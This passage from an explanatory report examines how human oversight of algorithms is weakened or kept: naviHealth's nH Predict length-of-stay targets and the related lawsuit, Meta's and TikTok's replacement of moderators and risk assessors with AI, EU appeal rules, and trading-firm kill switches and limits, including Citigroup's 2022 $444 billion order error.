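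That leaves room for an exception only if another patient leaves early. If one of the ten patients needs 10 extra days, the other nine have to leave a combined 9 days sooner than predicted. As Ross and Herman describe the calculation, the target also limits only stays that run longer than predicted. A coordinator whose patients all went home two days early would meet it, even though she had departed from the algorithm every time.

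The drop from 3% to 1% may overstate how much stricter the target became. The 2023 document counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home, and the 2022 document didn't mention them. Short stays lower the total, which makes the target easier to meet. Even so, the coordinators in one internal presentation met the target early in 2023 but were above it by the summer.

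### From target to punishment

The documents establish that the target existed, but the evidence that naviHealth punished people for missing it comes from former employees. Three of them, two speaking anonymously, told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline or dismissal if their patients stayed too long, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days.

The third, an occupational therapist named Amber Lynch, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay. She also said she had missed deadlines for filing documentation because she had too many patients, so her dismissal doesn't clearly show that someone lost her job for disagreeing with an algorithm. A current coordinator described a caseload of 27 patients that had risen to 40 in one recent week, which would make it hard to examine any prediction closely, whatever the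 target.

Coordinators were also under pressure over appeals. Lynch recalled a supervisor telling her that too many of her patients were appealing and asking whether she had found out why. By her account, a coordinator could look bad if a patient stayed too long or objected to leaving.

Some of the former staff thought the tool was useful because it helped them understand what a patient would need. One pointed out that patients usually want to go home, where they are less likely to catch an infection. Nursing homes had also made good money for decades by keeping patients longer than necessary, so a company could have good reasons to want shorter stays. The former staff objected to managers treating the tool's estimates as deadlines.

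Coordinators' objections didn't always count either. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained that physician reviewers were cutting off patients the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. According to internal messages, a supervisor replied that one reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." naviHealth said it knew of no such complaints and that it trained its physicians to read everything.

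Until November 2023, naviHealth's rules also barred its frontline coordinators from approving rehabilitation for most people who already lived in a nursing home. They had to send those requests to the physicians, who nearly always refused them, according to a current and a former employee. naviHealth disputed this, and said that it didn't know its denial rates and that complex cases needed a doctor. If the employees are right, naviHealth was using the physicians to bypass its coordinators.

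### What UnitedHealth says

UnitedHealth has consistently said that nH Predict is a guide for planning care and does not decide coverage. It told Ross and Herman that the 1% target was one of several measures and was based on company-wide data, and that supervisors treated a missed target as a reason to look more closely, not as a verdict on the employee. That account is hard to reconcile with a document that lists the target among a coordinator's own goals for the year, though a listed goal may matter little.

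The fullest version of the company's account is UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed in February in a lawsuit by patients and their families. It describes a workforce of about 2,000 care coordinators and 122 medical directors. A coordinator may approve coverage but not deny it. If she can't tell whether a patient still qualifies, she refers the case to a medical director, who reviews it individually under Medicare's criteria and doesn't rely on nH Predict. The company says the tool helps coordinators choose when to review a patient, but that they set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. It also says they haven't used the tool since May 2023 when deciding whether to authorise care in advance.

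This differs from the account of the former coordinators, who told Ross and Herman that most of their requests to extend a stay were denied. If a coordinator could approve more days herself, she would not have needed to ask. Practice may have changed since 2023, or coordinators may have had an authority on paper that they didn't feel free to use, but the filing doesn't show which.

Performance targets for coordinators can raise the number of denials because, by UnitedHealth's own account, a patient's case reaches a medical director only if a coordinator refers it. The company objected to handing over the targets, arguing that people who can't deny coverage can't show how the company denies it. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients whose predicted dates have arrived. She approves more time for 40 and refers 60, and the medical directors deny 80% of those, or 48. If a target persuades her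 to approve only 20, she refers 80, and the medical directors deny 64 at the same rate. Denials rise by a third, although no physician has changed her standards or looked at the algorithm.

The example assumes that the additional referrals are no stronger than the earlier ones. If the physicians read carefully, they should catch some of the patients the coordinator should have approved. But with about 16 coordinators for every medical director, they may not be able to read that carefully.

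### When the patient wins

Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the patients' main pleading, lists five stages for appealing a denial. The case goes first to the insurer, then twice to an outside body called a quality improvement organisation, then to an administrative law judge, and finally to the Medicare Appeals Council. When an insurer is about to stop paying for a stay, appealing to the outside body is the quickest way to challenge that decision.

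The outside body doesn't answer to the insurer, but a former coordinator told Ross and Herman that in practice its rulings against the insurer gave patients only a few more days. Her supervisor had told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so that naviHealth could start another review, which she said almost always ended in another denial. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022 and lost the third, which came a few days after the second. He went home with a fever and was back in hospital the next day with what turned out to be bacterial meningitis.

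naviHealth said that repeat denials can have good explanations. For example, a patient may have been waiting for a wheelchair ramp that someone has since installed. In other cases, it said, the company simply disagrees with the outside body. The second explanation is more troubling, because it means that the operator can treat an independent ruling as one opinion and issue a fresh denial. A patient's condition does change, so no ruling could bind an insurer forever. But if each ruling lasts only until the next set of records, the patient has to win every time and the insurer only once.

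The complaint's best-known figure is a 90% error rate for nH Predict. Potter (2026) explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that this is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, a figure taken from a study of a different kind of insurance. On those numbers, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true rate of wrong denials is likely well below 90%, but nobody can calculate it from the appeals. A reversal also shows only that someone disagreed with the company's final decision, not that the algorithm made an error.

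### The lawsuit so far

The families filed *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter, his insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. The families allege in the complaint that naviHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the algorithm, but they cite STAT's reporting for both the punishments and the 1% target, so the complaint is not an independent source for either.

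In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining contract dispute is about whether UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make coverage decisions. The court could decide that without considering the target or whether it changed anybody's judgment.

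The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, nonetheless required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 on how naviHealth evaluated, paid and disciplined its care coordinators and medical directors. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, the patients won at least part of what they had asked for in six of seven categories. The order deals only with evidence, and the magistrate judge expressly left for later whether the company uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions.

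No court had answered that by September 2026. In its *Scheduling Order* (2026) of 1 September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota let UnitedHealth amend its defence, gave the patients until 14 October to disclose their experts, and told both sides to propose new dates for later steps. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), from May, gave the patients until 31 December to ask to sue on behalf of everyone affected and scheduled the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027. Those dates may since have moved.

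### The missing comparison

The March order cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The rise can't be attributed to the algorithm alone, because the insurer took on the company and the algorithm together, and UnitedHealth points out that the investigation also covered other automated tools. The rise is even weaker evidence about the effect of the agreement targets, which date to 2022 and 2023 according to the internal documents.

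With enough of the personnel records, a researcher could follow the same coordinators from 2022 into 2023 and see whether they approved fewer extensions once the target tightened. But if naviHealth tightened the target for everyone at once, there would be no comparison group, and anything else that changed that year could explain the result. UnitedHealth also told the court that managers' notes are not part of personnel files, so the records may omit informal reprimands or the reasons for dismissals.

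The Gujarat experiment had a control group, so researchers can attribute the more honest reports to the new rules. However, its auditors were measuring smoke and waste water, and they had no algorithm's estimate of what the reading should be. naviHealth's coordinators saw an algorithm's answer and had a target for matching it, but nobody knows how many more days of care they would have approved without the target.

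## What has happened to human reviewers in content moderation?

naviHealth kept its coordinators and measured them against an algorithm. Social media companies have gone further and given much of the reviewing to the software itself. Their moderators decide which posts, videos and accounts break a platform's rules, and few of them ever had much power to refuse what the company wanted.

### From post to appeal

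When someone uploads a post, software estimates how likely it is to break a rule. The software removes the post if the estimate is high enough and leaves it up if the estimate is low. Human moderators review the posts in between and many that users report. A user who disagrees with a removal can appeal, and another person or model then reviews the case.

The company chooses the cut-offs, so it controls how many posts moderators review. Suppose it sends them every post that scores between 40 and 90 out of 100. If it narrows the band to between 60 and 80, the moderators keep the same powers but review far fewer posts.

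The video platform TikTok took down more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and used automated detection for over 97% of them, according to *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026). At most about 5.6 million were removed without it. These may include some of the hardest cases, since a former moderator told Elton that people deal with whatever the algorithm misses.

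Moderators also produce the labels that train and test the software. Meta trained its language models partly on human reviewers' decisions in appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. Reviewers who decide appeals carefully therefore make it easier for Meta to replace them.

### Applying a rule and stopping a launch

A moderator can decide that a particular post stays up, but she can't veto a change to the rules. If the company starts allowing an insult that it used to ban and she keeps removing it, her removals are mistakes under the new rules.

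The company also gains almost nothing from having a more compliant reviewer judge a single post by an ordinary user. Posts by presidents and big advertisers are different, but a platform usually has little reason to pressure a moderator over a verdict. It has a much stronger reason to care about how many posts she reviews and what she costs.

At Meta, reviewers used to assess whether a new feature might violate privacy, harm children or spread misleading content. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported, from internal documents and interviews, that updates couldn't go out to users until these risk assessors approved them. The assessors could therefore block a product launch, which can be worth a great deal to the company. This makes them a much better test of whether replaceability weakens a veto than the far larger number of people who review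 posts.

### Contractors and their scores

Platforms often hire moderators through other companies. Meta has paid people at firms such as Accenture to review posts, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Such a firm can replace any of its moderators and can itself be replaced by Meta. The moderator's direct boss didn't write the rules, can't change them, and needs Meta to renew the contract.

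In 2019 the journalist Casey Newton described for The Verge how Cognizant, a Facebook contractor, checked moderators' work at its site in Phoenix, Arizona. Auditors re-checked about 50 or 60 of each moderator's decisions a week, and the target was 95% accuracy. Moderators could lose their jobs over a few errors in a week. One moderator objected that the score only measured agreement with the auditor. If he and the auditor both left up an obvious advertisement for heroin, his decision would count as correct.

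With a sample of 50 decisions a week, a moderator misses the 95% target if she disagrees with the auditors three times. Someone who agrees with them 95% of the time in the long run would still miss it in about 46% of weeks by chance alone. To miss it in only about 8% of weeks, she would have to agree with them 98% of the time. This gives her good reason to spend her effort guessing what the auditor will think.

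Scoring moderators on accuracy resembles the length-of-stay target at naviHealth, except that a human auditor sets the expected answer. It's also easier to defend, because two users who post the same thing should get the same result, and a moderator who follows her own views of what people should see is doing the job badly. An accuracy score helps catch that, but it penalises a moderator equally for misreading the rule and for reading it better than the auditor did.

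Newton's account shows that moderators worked under a threat of dismissal tied to their verdicts, but not how often they protected their scores by giving verdicts they believed were wrong. To find out, a researcher would have to compare moderators' scored decisions with their private judgments of the same posts.

### The disputes in Kenya

The best-known dismissals of moderators happened in Nairobi, where the contractor Sama reviewed Facebook posts from several African countries. Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, organised his colleagues in 2019 to demand better pay and conditions, and Sama dismissed him. According to a 2022 TIME investigation, his dismissal letter accused him of bullying and coercion, and of putting Sama's relationship with its client at risk. He sued Sama and Meta.

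In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Meta and lay off about 260 people. Meta moved the work to another contractor, Majorel. More than 180 of the moderators sued, arguing that the layoffs were unlawful and that Majorel was refusing to hire people who had worked for Sama.

Meta argued that it had not employed the moderators and that Kenyan courts had no power over it. Kenya's employment court disagreed in both cases in 2023. In the larger one, it provisionally treated Meta as the moderators' employer and ordered a halt to the dismissals while the case continued. The Court of Appeal rejected Meta's challenge in September 2024 and let both cases against it go ahead in Kenya. None of these rulings decided whether Meta or its contractors had broken the law.

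The cases affect how much it costs a platform to replace its reviewers. If the platform can drop a contractor and leave the contractor to deal with the lawsuits, replacing 260 reviewers is cheap. If courts treat the platform as an employer, it has to add those lawsuits to the cost. However, neither case is about a moderator who refused to approve something. Motaung's dismissal is evidence that organising was dangerous for a moderator, but not that disagreeing about a post was.

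### How Meta's risk assessors lost their gate

Meta took power away from its risk assessors in stages, and it began with their authority rather than their jobs.

In February 2025, an internal post at Meta announced that privacy teams would have less authority to delay launches. Product teams would have the final say over which privacy risks were acceptable and whether to release a product, according to Huang's *Meta Curbs Privacy Teams’ Sway Over Product Releases*. Executives had complained that the reviews were slowing launches.

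Allyn and Bond reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and, in most cases, receive an "instant decision" from an AI system that listed the risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team would then confirm that it had met those requirements. People would still review some projects, such as those with new kinds of risk, but no longer by default, and the product team would decide which projects they reviewed.

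In October 2025, Meta reportedly laid off more than 100 people from its privacy and risk teams. According to an internal memo quoted in Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, automation meant that "we don't need as many roles."

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, denied that Meta was replacing human judgment. IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* quotes him as saying, "AI is not making risk decisions at Meta." He said that people write the rules in advance, software applies them, and anything the rules don't cover goes to a person. That way, nobody has to remember, for instance, every requirement for deleting data. Meta also told Allyn and Bond that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results.

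Sherman and the internal documents may both be right. People who write the rules have what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control over the outcome, but they decide before they have seen the product. A risk assessor reviewing a finished feature could notice something that nobody had thought to write a rule about and stop it. Under the new system, she can do that only if the feature reaches her, which depends partly on how a product team fills in its own questionnaire. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, pointed out that Meta judges such teams partly on how fast they launch.

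"Low-risk" also covers more than it might seem. The documents showed that Meta was considering automated reviews in areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. Sherman confirmed that the process would start with privacy, AI governance, youth protection, and safety and security. He said it would handle only the parts that don't need a nuanced discussion. That may be sensible, since a rule that a teenager's account must be private by default doesn't need to be discussed every time it applies.

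By March 2026 Meta was describing the change as a success. In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, Protti (2026), the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, wrote that the goal was to make manual processes "the fallback — not the default." He said that AI usually does a first pass, which experts double-check, and that it can flag problems while engineers are still writing the code. Meta does tens of thousands of these reviews a year, by his account. If the number is 30,000 and people fully review a tenth, how much protection that gives depends on whether the worst products are among those 3,000.

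This is the clearest case of bypass in or near content moderation. A former executive told Allyn and Bond that less "scrutiny and opposition" would mean higher risks, and the assessors used to provide both. Nobody outside Meta has published how many launches they blocked before 2025, or what became of those launches. If they approved nearly everything after a delay, Meta removed a formality. The executives' complaint suggests that the reviews had some effect, but it is weak evidence because a slow formality would have annoyed them too.

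The law gave the assessors only limited protection. Current and former employees told Allyn and Bond that Meta had to conduct privacy reviews because of its agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Meta kept conducting reviews but changed who performed them and who had the final say. In the European Union, where Meta faces stricter rules, the company said in an internal announcement that its Irish headquarters would continue to make decisions about products and user data.

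### Language models take over the queue

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Meta (2026) promised to deploy the systems only once they consistently outperformed its existing methods. It also kept some decisions for people, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

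By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle. Meta wanted to automate at least 90% of the work in some categories by the end of the year, according to Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, which draws on reporting by the Financial Times. According to heise online's summary of the same reporting, contractors were the first to lose work, because Meta didn't renew their contracts. Informants expected the company to save billions of dollars and spend the money on AI, but Meta denied that cost was the motive.

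Meta's wider plans for replacing staff went less smoothly. The company explored cutting many teams by as much as 60%, then dropped the most aggressive part of the plan when the technology fell short, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, an account of a Reuters investigation. Even a company that badly wants to automate can find that the replacement isn't good enough. That makes staff harder to replace, and it protected some Meta employees for a while. The investigation covered Meta's workforce in general, so it doesn't show how many of those employees were moderators or risk assessors.

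Meta has also replaced an automated reviewer. It had been using Google's Gemini model for moderation and told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. An ordinary explanation is that Meta would rather use its own model than a competitor's, and there is no evidence that it compared how lenient the two were. Still, an operator could use such a switch to choose a model that gives the answers it prefers.

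### What 13% and 10% leave out

Meta's main defence is that, on average, the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that Meta gave the Financial Times those numbers in June and repeated them to the Guardian in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". If the numbers are right, many users are better off. But they would not settle whether accuracy alone could justify giving up a human veto, even on Meta's own platforms.

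The figure of 13% fewer mistakes is given without the human reviewers' error rate. That reduction would mean an error rate of 8.7% if reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong, or 1.74% if they get 2% wrong.

An average can also hide a group for whom results got worse. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language, and 90% of posts are in English. If the models cut the error rate to 8% in English but raise it to 15% in all other languages, the overall rate still falls to 8.7%, as advertised. Staff told the Guardian that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English. Meta claimed nearly the opposite in its March announcement, saying that the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online and can pick up regional slang. Error rates for each language would show which account is correct.

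The test result also depends on who decides what counts as a mistake. If the test compares the model's answers with those of Meta's own reviewers, it measures agreement with them, the same problem as in the Phoenix heroin example. The training data adds to this concern because a model that learned from reviewers' past decisions may share their blind spots. Meta's rules could also be bad, even if the model follows them perfectly.

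Wrongful removals can increase even when the error rate falls. Suppose people remove 1,000 posts a day, 100 of them (10%) by mistake. A cheaper system that removes 2,000 posts with an 8.7% error rate would make 174 mistakes. This might explain how Meta's figures and its critics' experience could both be accurate. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier monthly rate, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But the group can only count the cases it learns about, and more people may have started reporting them.

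Software can also make the same mistake everywhere at once. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a US protest movement, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. According to Wallace, Meta first blamed unusually high activity, then said its automated protections had reacted to an AI tool that was reading profiles and posts in bursts. One case can't refute an average, but this one shows that a count of mistakes doesn't measure the harm they do. The suspension mattered far more that day than it would have on a quiet one.

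In Brazil, the electoral court ordered Meta to treat both presidential candidates equally after President Lula's campaign accused the company of restricting his reach. Meta denied treating them unequally and blamed technical errors. It listed 17 measures for the court, including a human review, within two hours, of any automatic restriction on the campaigns' advertising accounts. Meta could evidently provide quick human review when it faced a daily fine of 500,000 reais (about $98,000).

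### The people who are left

Meta employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that they were working in "skeleton teams". Harrison Dupré describes some teams as having two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* describes cuts of half or two-thirds. In both accounts, some teams lost at least half of their staff.

One employee had repeatedly tried to contact other teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed. Another said that even users who know someone at Meta struggle to reach anyone who can help. An employee who spots a wrongful ban in such a company may be free to object, but she has nobody to send the objection to. She has lost what Sterz and colleagues call causal power, even though nobody threatened or overruled her.

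The cuts could also have left a more lenient group behind through selection, as among the 100 reviewers whose strictest members kept leaving. When Meta lets a contract expire, everyone working on it loses the work, strict and lenient alike, so the average strictness of those who remain needn't change. Layoffs inside Meta could have been more selective. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by the advocacy network APC, reports that the 8,000 people Meta laid off in May 2026 included staff from integrity teams, which handle harmful content. Without the earlier decisions of both those who left and those who stayed, nobody can tell whether the cuts fell harder on people who said no.

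### TikTok in London and Berlin

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of moderators in London, who were about to vote on whether to have a union represent them. Dismissed workers later brought legal claims, arguing that TikTok had cut their jobs to stop them from organising. TikTok called the claims baseless and described the layoffs as part of a global reorganisation that included greater use of AI.

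Events in Germany give TikTok's explanation some support. The company had already decided to close a team of about 150 people in Berlin and move their work to AI and contractors. The Berlin staff went on strike that July with the union ver.di, demanding better severance pay and longer notice, and complained that they had trained the software that was taking their jobs. TikTok was evidently cutting moderators in more than one country, but it could still have chosen which week to announce the London cuts. Internal documents showing when TikTok settled on the date would be better evidence than either side's account.

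A union can give moderators more power even if it takes no position on individual videos, because it can make dismissal slower and more expensive and lets moderators object together. But moderators who strike have less leverage when software already handles nearly all removals, and those in Berlin were bargaining mainly over the terms on which they would leave.

### The right to a human appeal

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires human involvement in one part of the pipeline, the handling of user complaints. It gives users at least six months to complain to a platform about a removal or a ban. Under Article 20(6), the platform must have appropriately qualified staff supervise its decisions on those complaints, and it may not make the decisions "solely on the basis of automated means." The smallest platforms are generally exempt.

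The rule doesn't cover the first decision, so software can remove a post by itself, and a person has to be involved only if the user complains. It's unclear how much that person has to do. A platform might have a model draft every answer while an employee approves them in batches, and argue that she was supervising. On a stricter reading, someone must consider each complaint, because otherwise the decision on it was automatic. The employee herself isn't protected under either reading, because the platform can replace her with any other qualified person.

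Outside the EU, users may have even less recourse. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) found that the only way to appeal against a wrongful ban is often through more AI. This is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise four months earlier to keep people involved in appeals against disabled accounts, unless those people oversee the system rather than read the appeals.

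Appeals change many moderation decisions. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. By the European Commission's count, users had challenged about 165 million decisions since 2024, and platforms had reversed around 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. As with insurance appeals, that percentage isn't the error rate for all removals. It also doesn't show how often a person, rather than a model, spotted the mistake.

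Still, those posts and accounts came back, whereas many other overseers fail to reverse the decisions they object to. This is probably in part because a reversal does the platform almost no harm. Restoring a holiday video delays no launch and loses no revenue, so a platform can let its appeal reviewers overturn its decisions millions of times without giving up anything it cares about.

Those reviewers also need to know why the user objects. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain their appeals or attach evidence. Meta denied breaking the law. If the Commission is right, reviewers had the authority to reverse a decision but often lacked the information that would have persuaded them to, for example, that a violent video came from a journalist documenting a war crime.

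An appeal provides a second opinion, but it isn't opinion shopping by the operator, because the user requests it. There is no allegation from the moderators or in the documents described here that a platform looked for a reviewer who would give the verdict it wanted. A platform would seldom need to, since it can get a different verdict by rewriting the rule or moving the cut-off.

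## Who can stop an algorithm in a trading firm?

Like social media companies, trading firms depend on cut-offs, such as the largest order their software may send to an exchange. A badly set cut-off can cost tens of millions of dollars in 15 minutes. Regulators have therefore specified who must be able to stop a trading algorithm, and when.

### Too many orders to approve

A bank that wants to sell a million shares rarely offers them all at once, because the price would drop before it had finished. A trader instead gives the whole order to an algorithm, which divides it into small pieces and decides when to send each one and at what price. Traders call the whole order the parent order and the pieces child orders. A volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm, for example, sends more child orders at times of day when the market is usually busy.

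A trader can review a parent order but not every child order that an algorithm splits it into. In May 2021, a fault at Citigroup's London trading arm generated about 600 orders a second for half an hour, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) on the firm from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of UK banks and large investment firms. At ten seconds per order, about 6,000 reviewers would have been needed to keep up.

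Some firms require a trader to authorise orders before they are sent. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, still counts this as algorithmic trading if a computer has chosen the price, timing or size (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). When a trader authorises a parent order, she approves an instruction, and the algorithm then makes many decisions that she never sees.

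That leaves three other points at which people can veto an algorithm. They can refuse to approve it before the firm uses it, set limits that it can't exceed, or switch it off while it runs. No algorithm should run without approval. Limits work even when nobody is watching, but only against trouble that somebody foresaw. The off switch helps only if somebody notices the trouble in time.

### What the law requires

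The main EU rules are RTS 6, a set of technical standards under MiFID II, the EU's law on investment firms. The European Commission issued them as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), and the UK kept them when it left the EU.

Under RTS 6, a person designated by senior management must authorise a trading algorithm before the firm deploys or substantially updates it. The firm must also record who made each material change and who approved it. But the article on authorisation doesn't require the designated person to be independent of the traders, or stop senior management from designating someone else if she refuses. Clinicians in Medicare's WISeR pilot are in a similar position, because the company needs a clinician's signature but can get it from a colleague if one refuses.

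Before deployment, the firm must set limits on the price, value and number of the algorithm's orders. Its systems must also keep unusually large orders out of the market. If an algorithm repeats a strategy more than a set number of times, the system must disable the algorithm until a designated staff member turns it back on. This is a strong form of human control, because the algorithm stays off if that person does nothing.

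A firm may send an order that its controls have blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function has to verify the exception and a designated individual has to authorise it, so a trader needs more than one person's agreement to override the block.

RTS 6 calls the off switch "kill functionality". It must let the firm immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at exchanges. The switch can't reverse a completed trade, so it matters a great deal how quickly someone uses it.

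Compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the law, may have no direct means of stopping an algorithm. An article in the RTS 6 chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* requires them to have at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work. They must also have, at all times, either direct access to the kill function or contact with the people who have it. A firm could therefore comply by giving its compliance officer the phone number of someone with access. The article doesn't specify whose view prevails if she asks for a shutdown and that person disagrees.

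Risk staff are more independent. Both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds. Under the European Commission's rules, the risk function can't be subordinate to the trader and must be able to challenge the trader.

Since 2010, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) has required brokers with access to an exchange to keep risk controls on the orders they send. The controls must reject orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look like mistakes in price or size. Each broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that they comply with the rule. The rule doesn't expressly require a kill switch.

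Rule 15c3-5 also requires the controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". This stops a client, such as a hedge fund trading through the broker, from loosening the limits on its own orders. It does little to protect a risk manager inside the broker whose bosses want looser limits, because the broker still has exclusive control if they overrule her.

### A $444 billion mistake

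On the morning of 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset a client's trade. The order system had separate fields for entering either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK financial markets. Each unit was worth almost $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

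The trader checked one value on the screen, −58,000,000, which looked right. But a data feed was unavailable, so the system had calculated that value by multiplying the number of units by a default price of −1. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings. By the PRA's count, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft blocks, the only kind a trader can override. The window showed 18 lines at a time, so reading everything would have meant scrolling through another 39 screens. A warning at the bottom was about the total value of the basket, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them. A final box showed a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

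| What happened to the order | Value |
|---|---|
| The trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| The trader entered | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected | $7 billion |
| The VWAP algorithm received | $189 billion |
| Automated controls suspended during trading | $163 billion |
| The algorithm sold | $1.4 billion |

Automated controls stopped about $255 billion, or 57% of the basket, before it reached the algorithm. The trader could have noticed the mistake on the order screen, in the list of warnings or in the final box, but missed it all three times.

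Other people missed it too. The team that normally monitored such trades was on scheduled leave, and the desk covering for it didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts about oversized orders. A second monitoring team, whose software filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

The trader found the error by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had booked the client's trade correctly. The firm's exposure looked badly wrong, so the trader went back to the order system and, after several attempts, cancelled the order at 09:10. Citigroup lost $48 million. A broad index of European shares had fallen by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, although the regulators say only that the fall coincided with the sales.

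Neither regulator reported any sign that the trader feared for their job or that a manager wanted the order to go through. The trader would surely have refused to sell $444 billion of shares if asked. They missed an error, and being harder to replace would not have helped them catch it. The soft block relied on the trader to recognise their own mistake. Traders were also used to the pop-up. After a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader on the same desk had indicated that it appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

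The automated controls were also flawed. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. The same kind of block in London would have cancelled the whole order, but the London desk didn't get one until 11 days after the mistake. The new limit was $4 billion, 69 times what the trader had meant to sell. A basket mistakenly worth $3 billion could still get past it, and stopping that basket might depend on someone reading the warnings.

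### Who could change the limits?

Hard blocks and automatic suspensions constrain the trader, but not the people who set them. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share when its price moved too far after the order arrived. The threshold had been 5%, so an order to sell a €100 share would pause if the price fell to €95. In March 2020 the firm's electronic execution desk raised the threshold to 15%, so the same order would not pause until the price fell to €85.

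Citigroup's trading desk had a sensible reason to loosen the control's 5% threshold. Prices were swinging wildly at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and a tight limit could interrupt ordinary trades. But nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error of May 2022. During the error, the control suspended eight orders worth $2.4 billion. The PRA concluded that the firm would have sold significantly less under the 5% threshold. Citigroup restored that threshold within days of the error.

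The electronic execution desk, which had loosened the limit, could also release the orders that this control suspended. On 2 May it was responsible for watching the alerts too, because it was covering for the absent monitoring team. Neither regulator suggests that the desk loosened the limit to make money, but a firm that wanted riskier trading could get it this way without overruling or dismissing anyone.

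Traders at Citigroup could sometimes change limits themselves. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size of the quotes that one system could send to clients. Each change needed approval from an internal risk and compliance council, but the traders didn't know that and never asked for it. Only 31 of the changes were increases, so the total makes the problem sound worse than it was, but the council had no practical say in any of them.

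A control can also disappear by accident. The fault that produced 600 orders a second in May 2021 began in January, when the business asked technology staff to switch off a check that duplicated another one. A software bug also switched off several other controls. Citigroup's risk staff didn't notice for four months, because disabled controls send no alerts. The exchange spotted the problem first, and by the time Citigroup stopped the flow, its software had generated more than a million orders.

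Citigroup had overseers who warned about its controls. In August 2020 its internal auditors reported that nobody in its Europe, Middle East and Africa business was monitoring whether traders' overrides of soft blocks were appropriate. The PRA also criticised the firm's controls repeatedly from 2018. Citigroup fixed most of the problems its auditors and compliance staff found during those years, but too late to prevent the error. Internal auditors can recommend a hard block, but the business has to install it.

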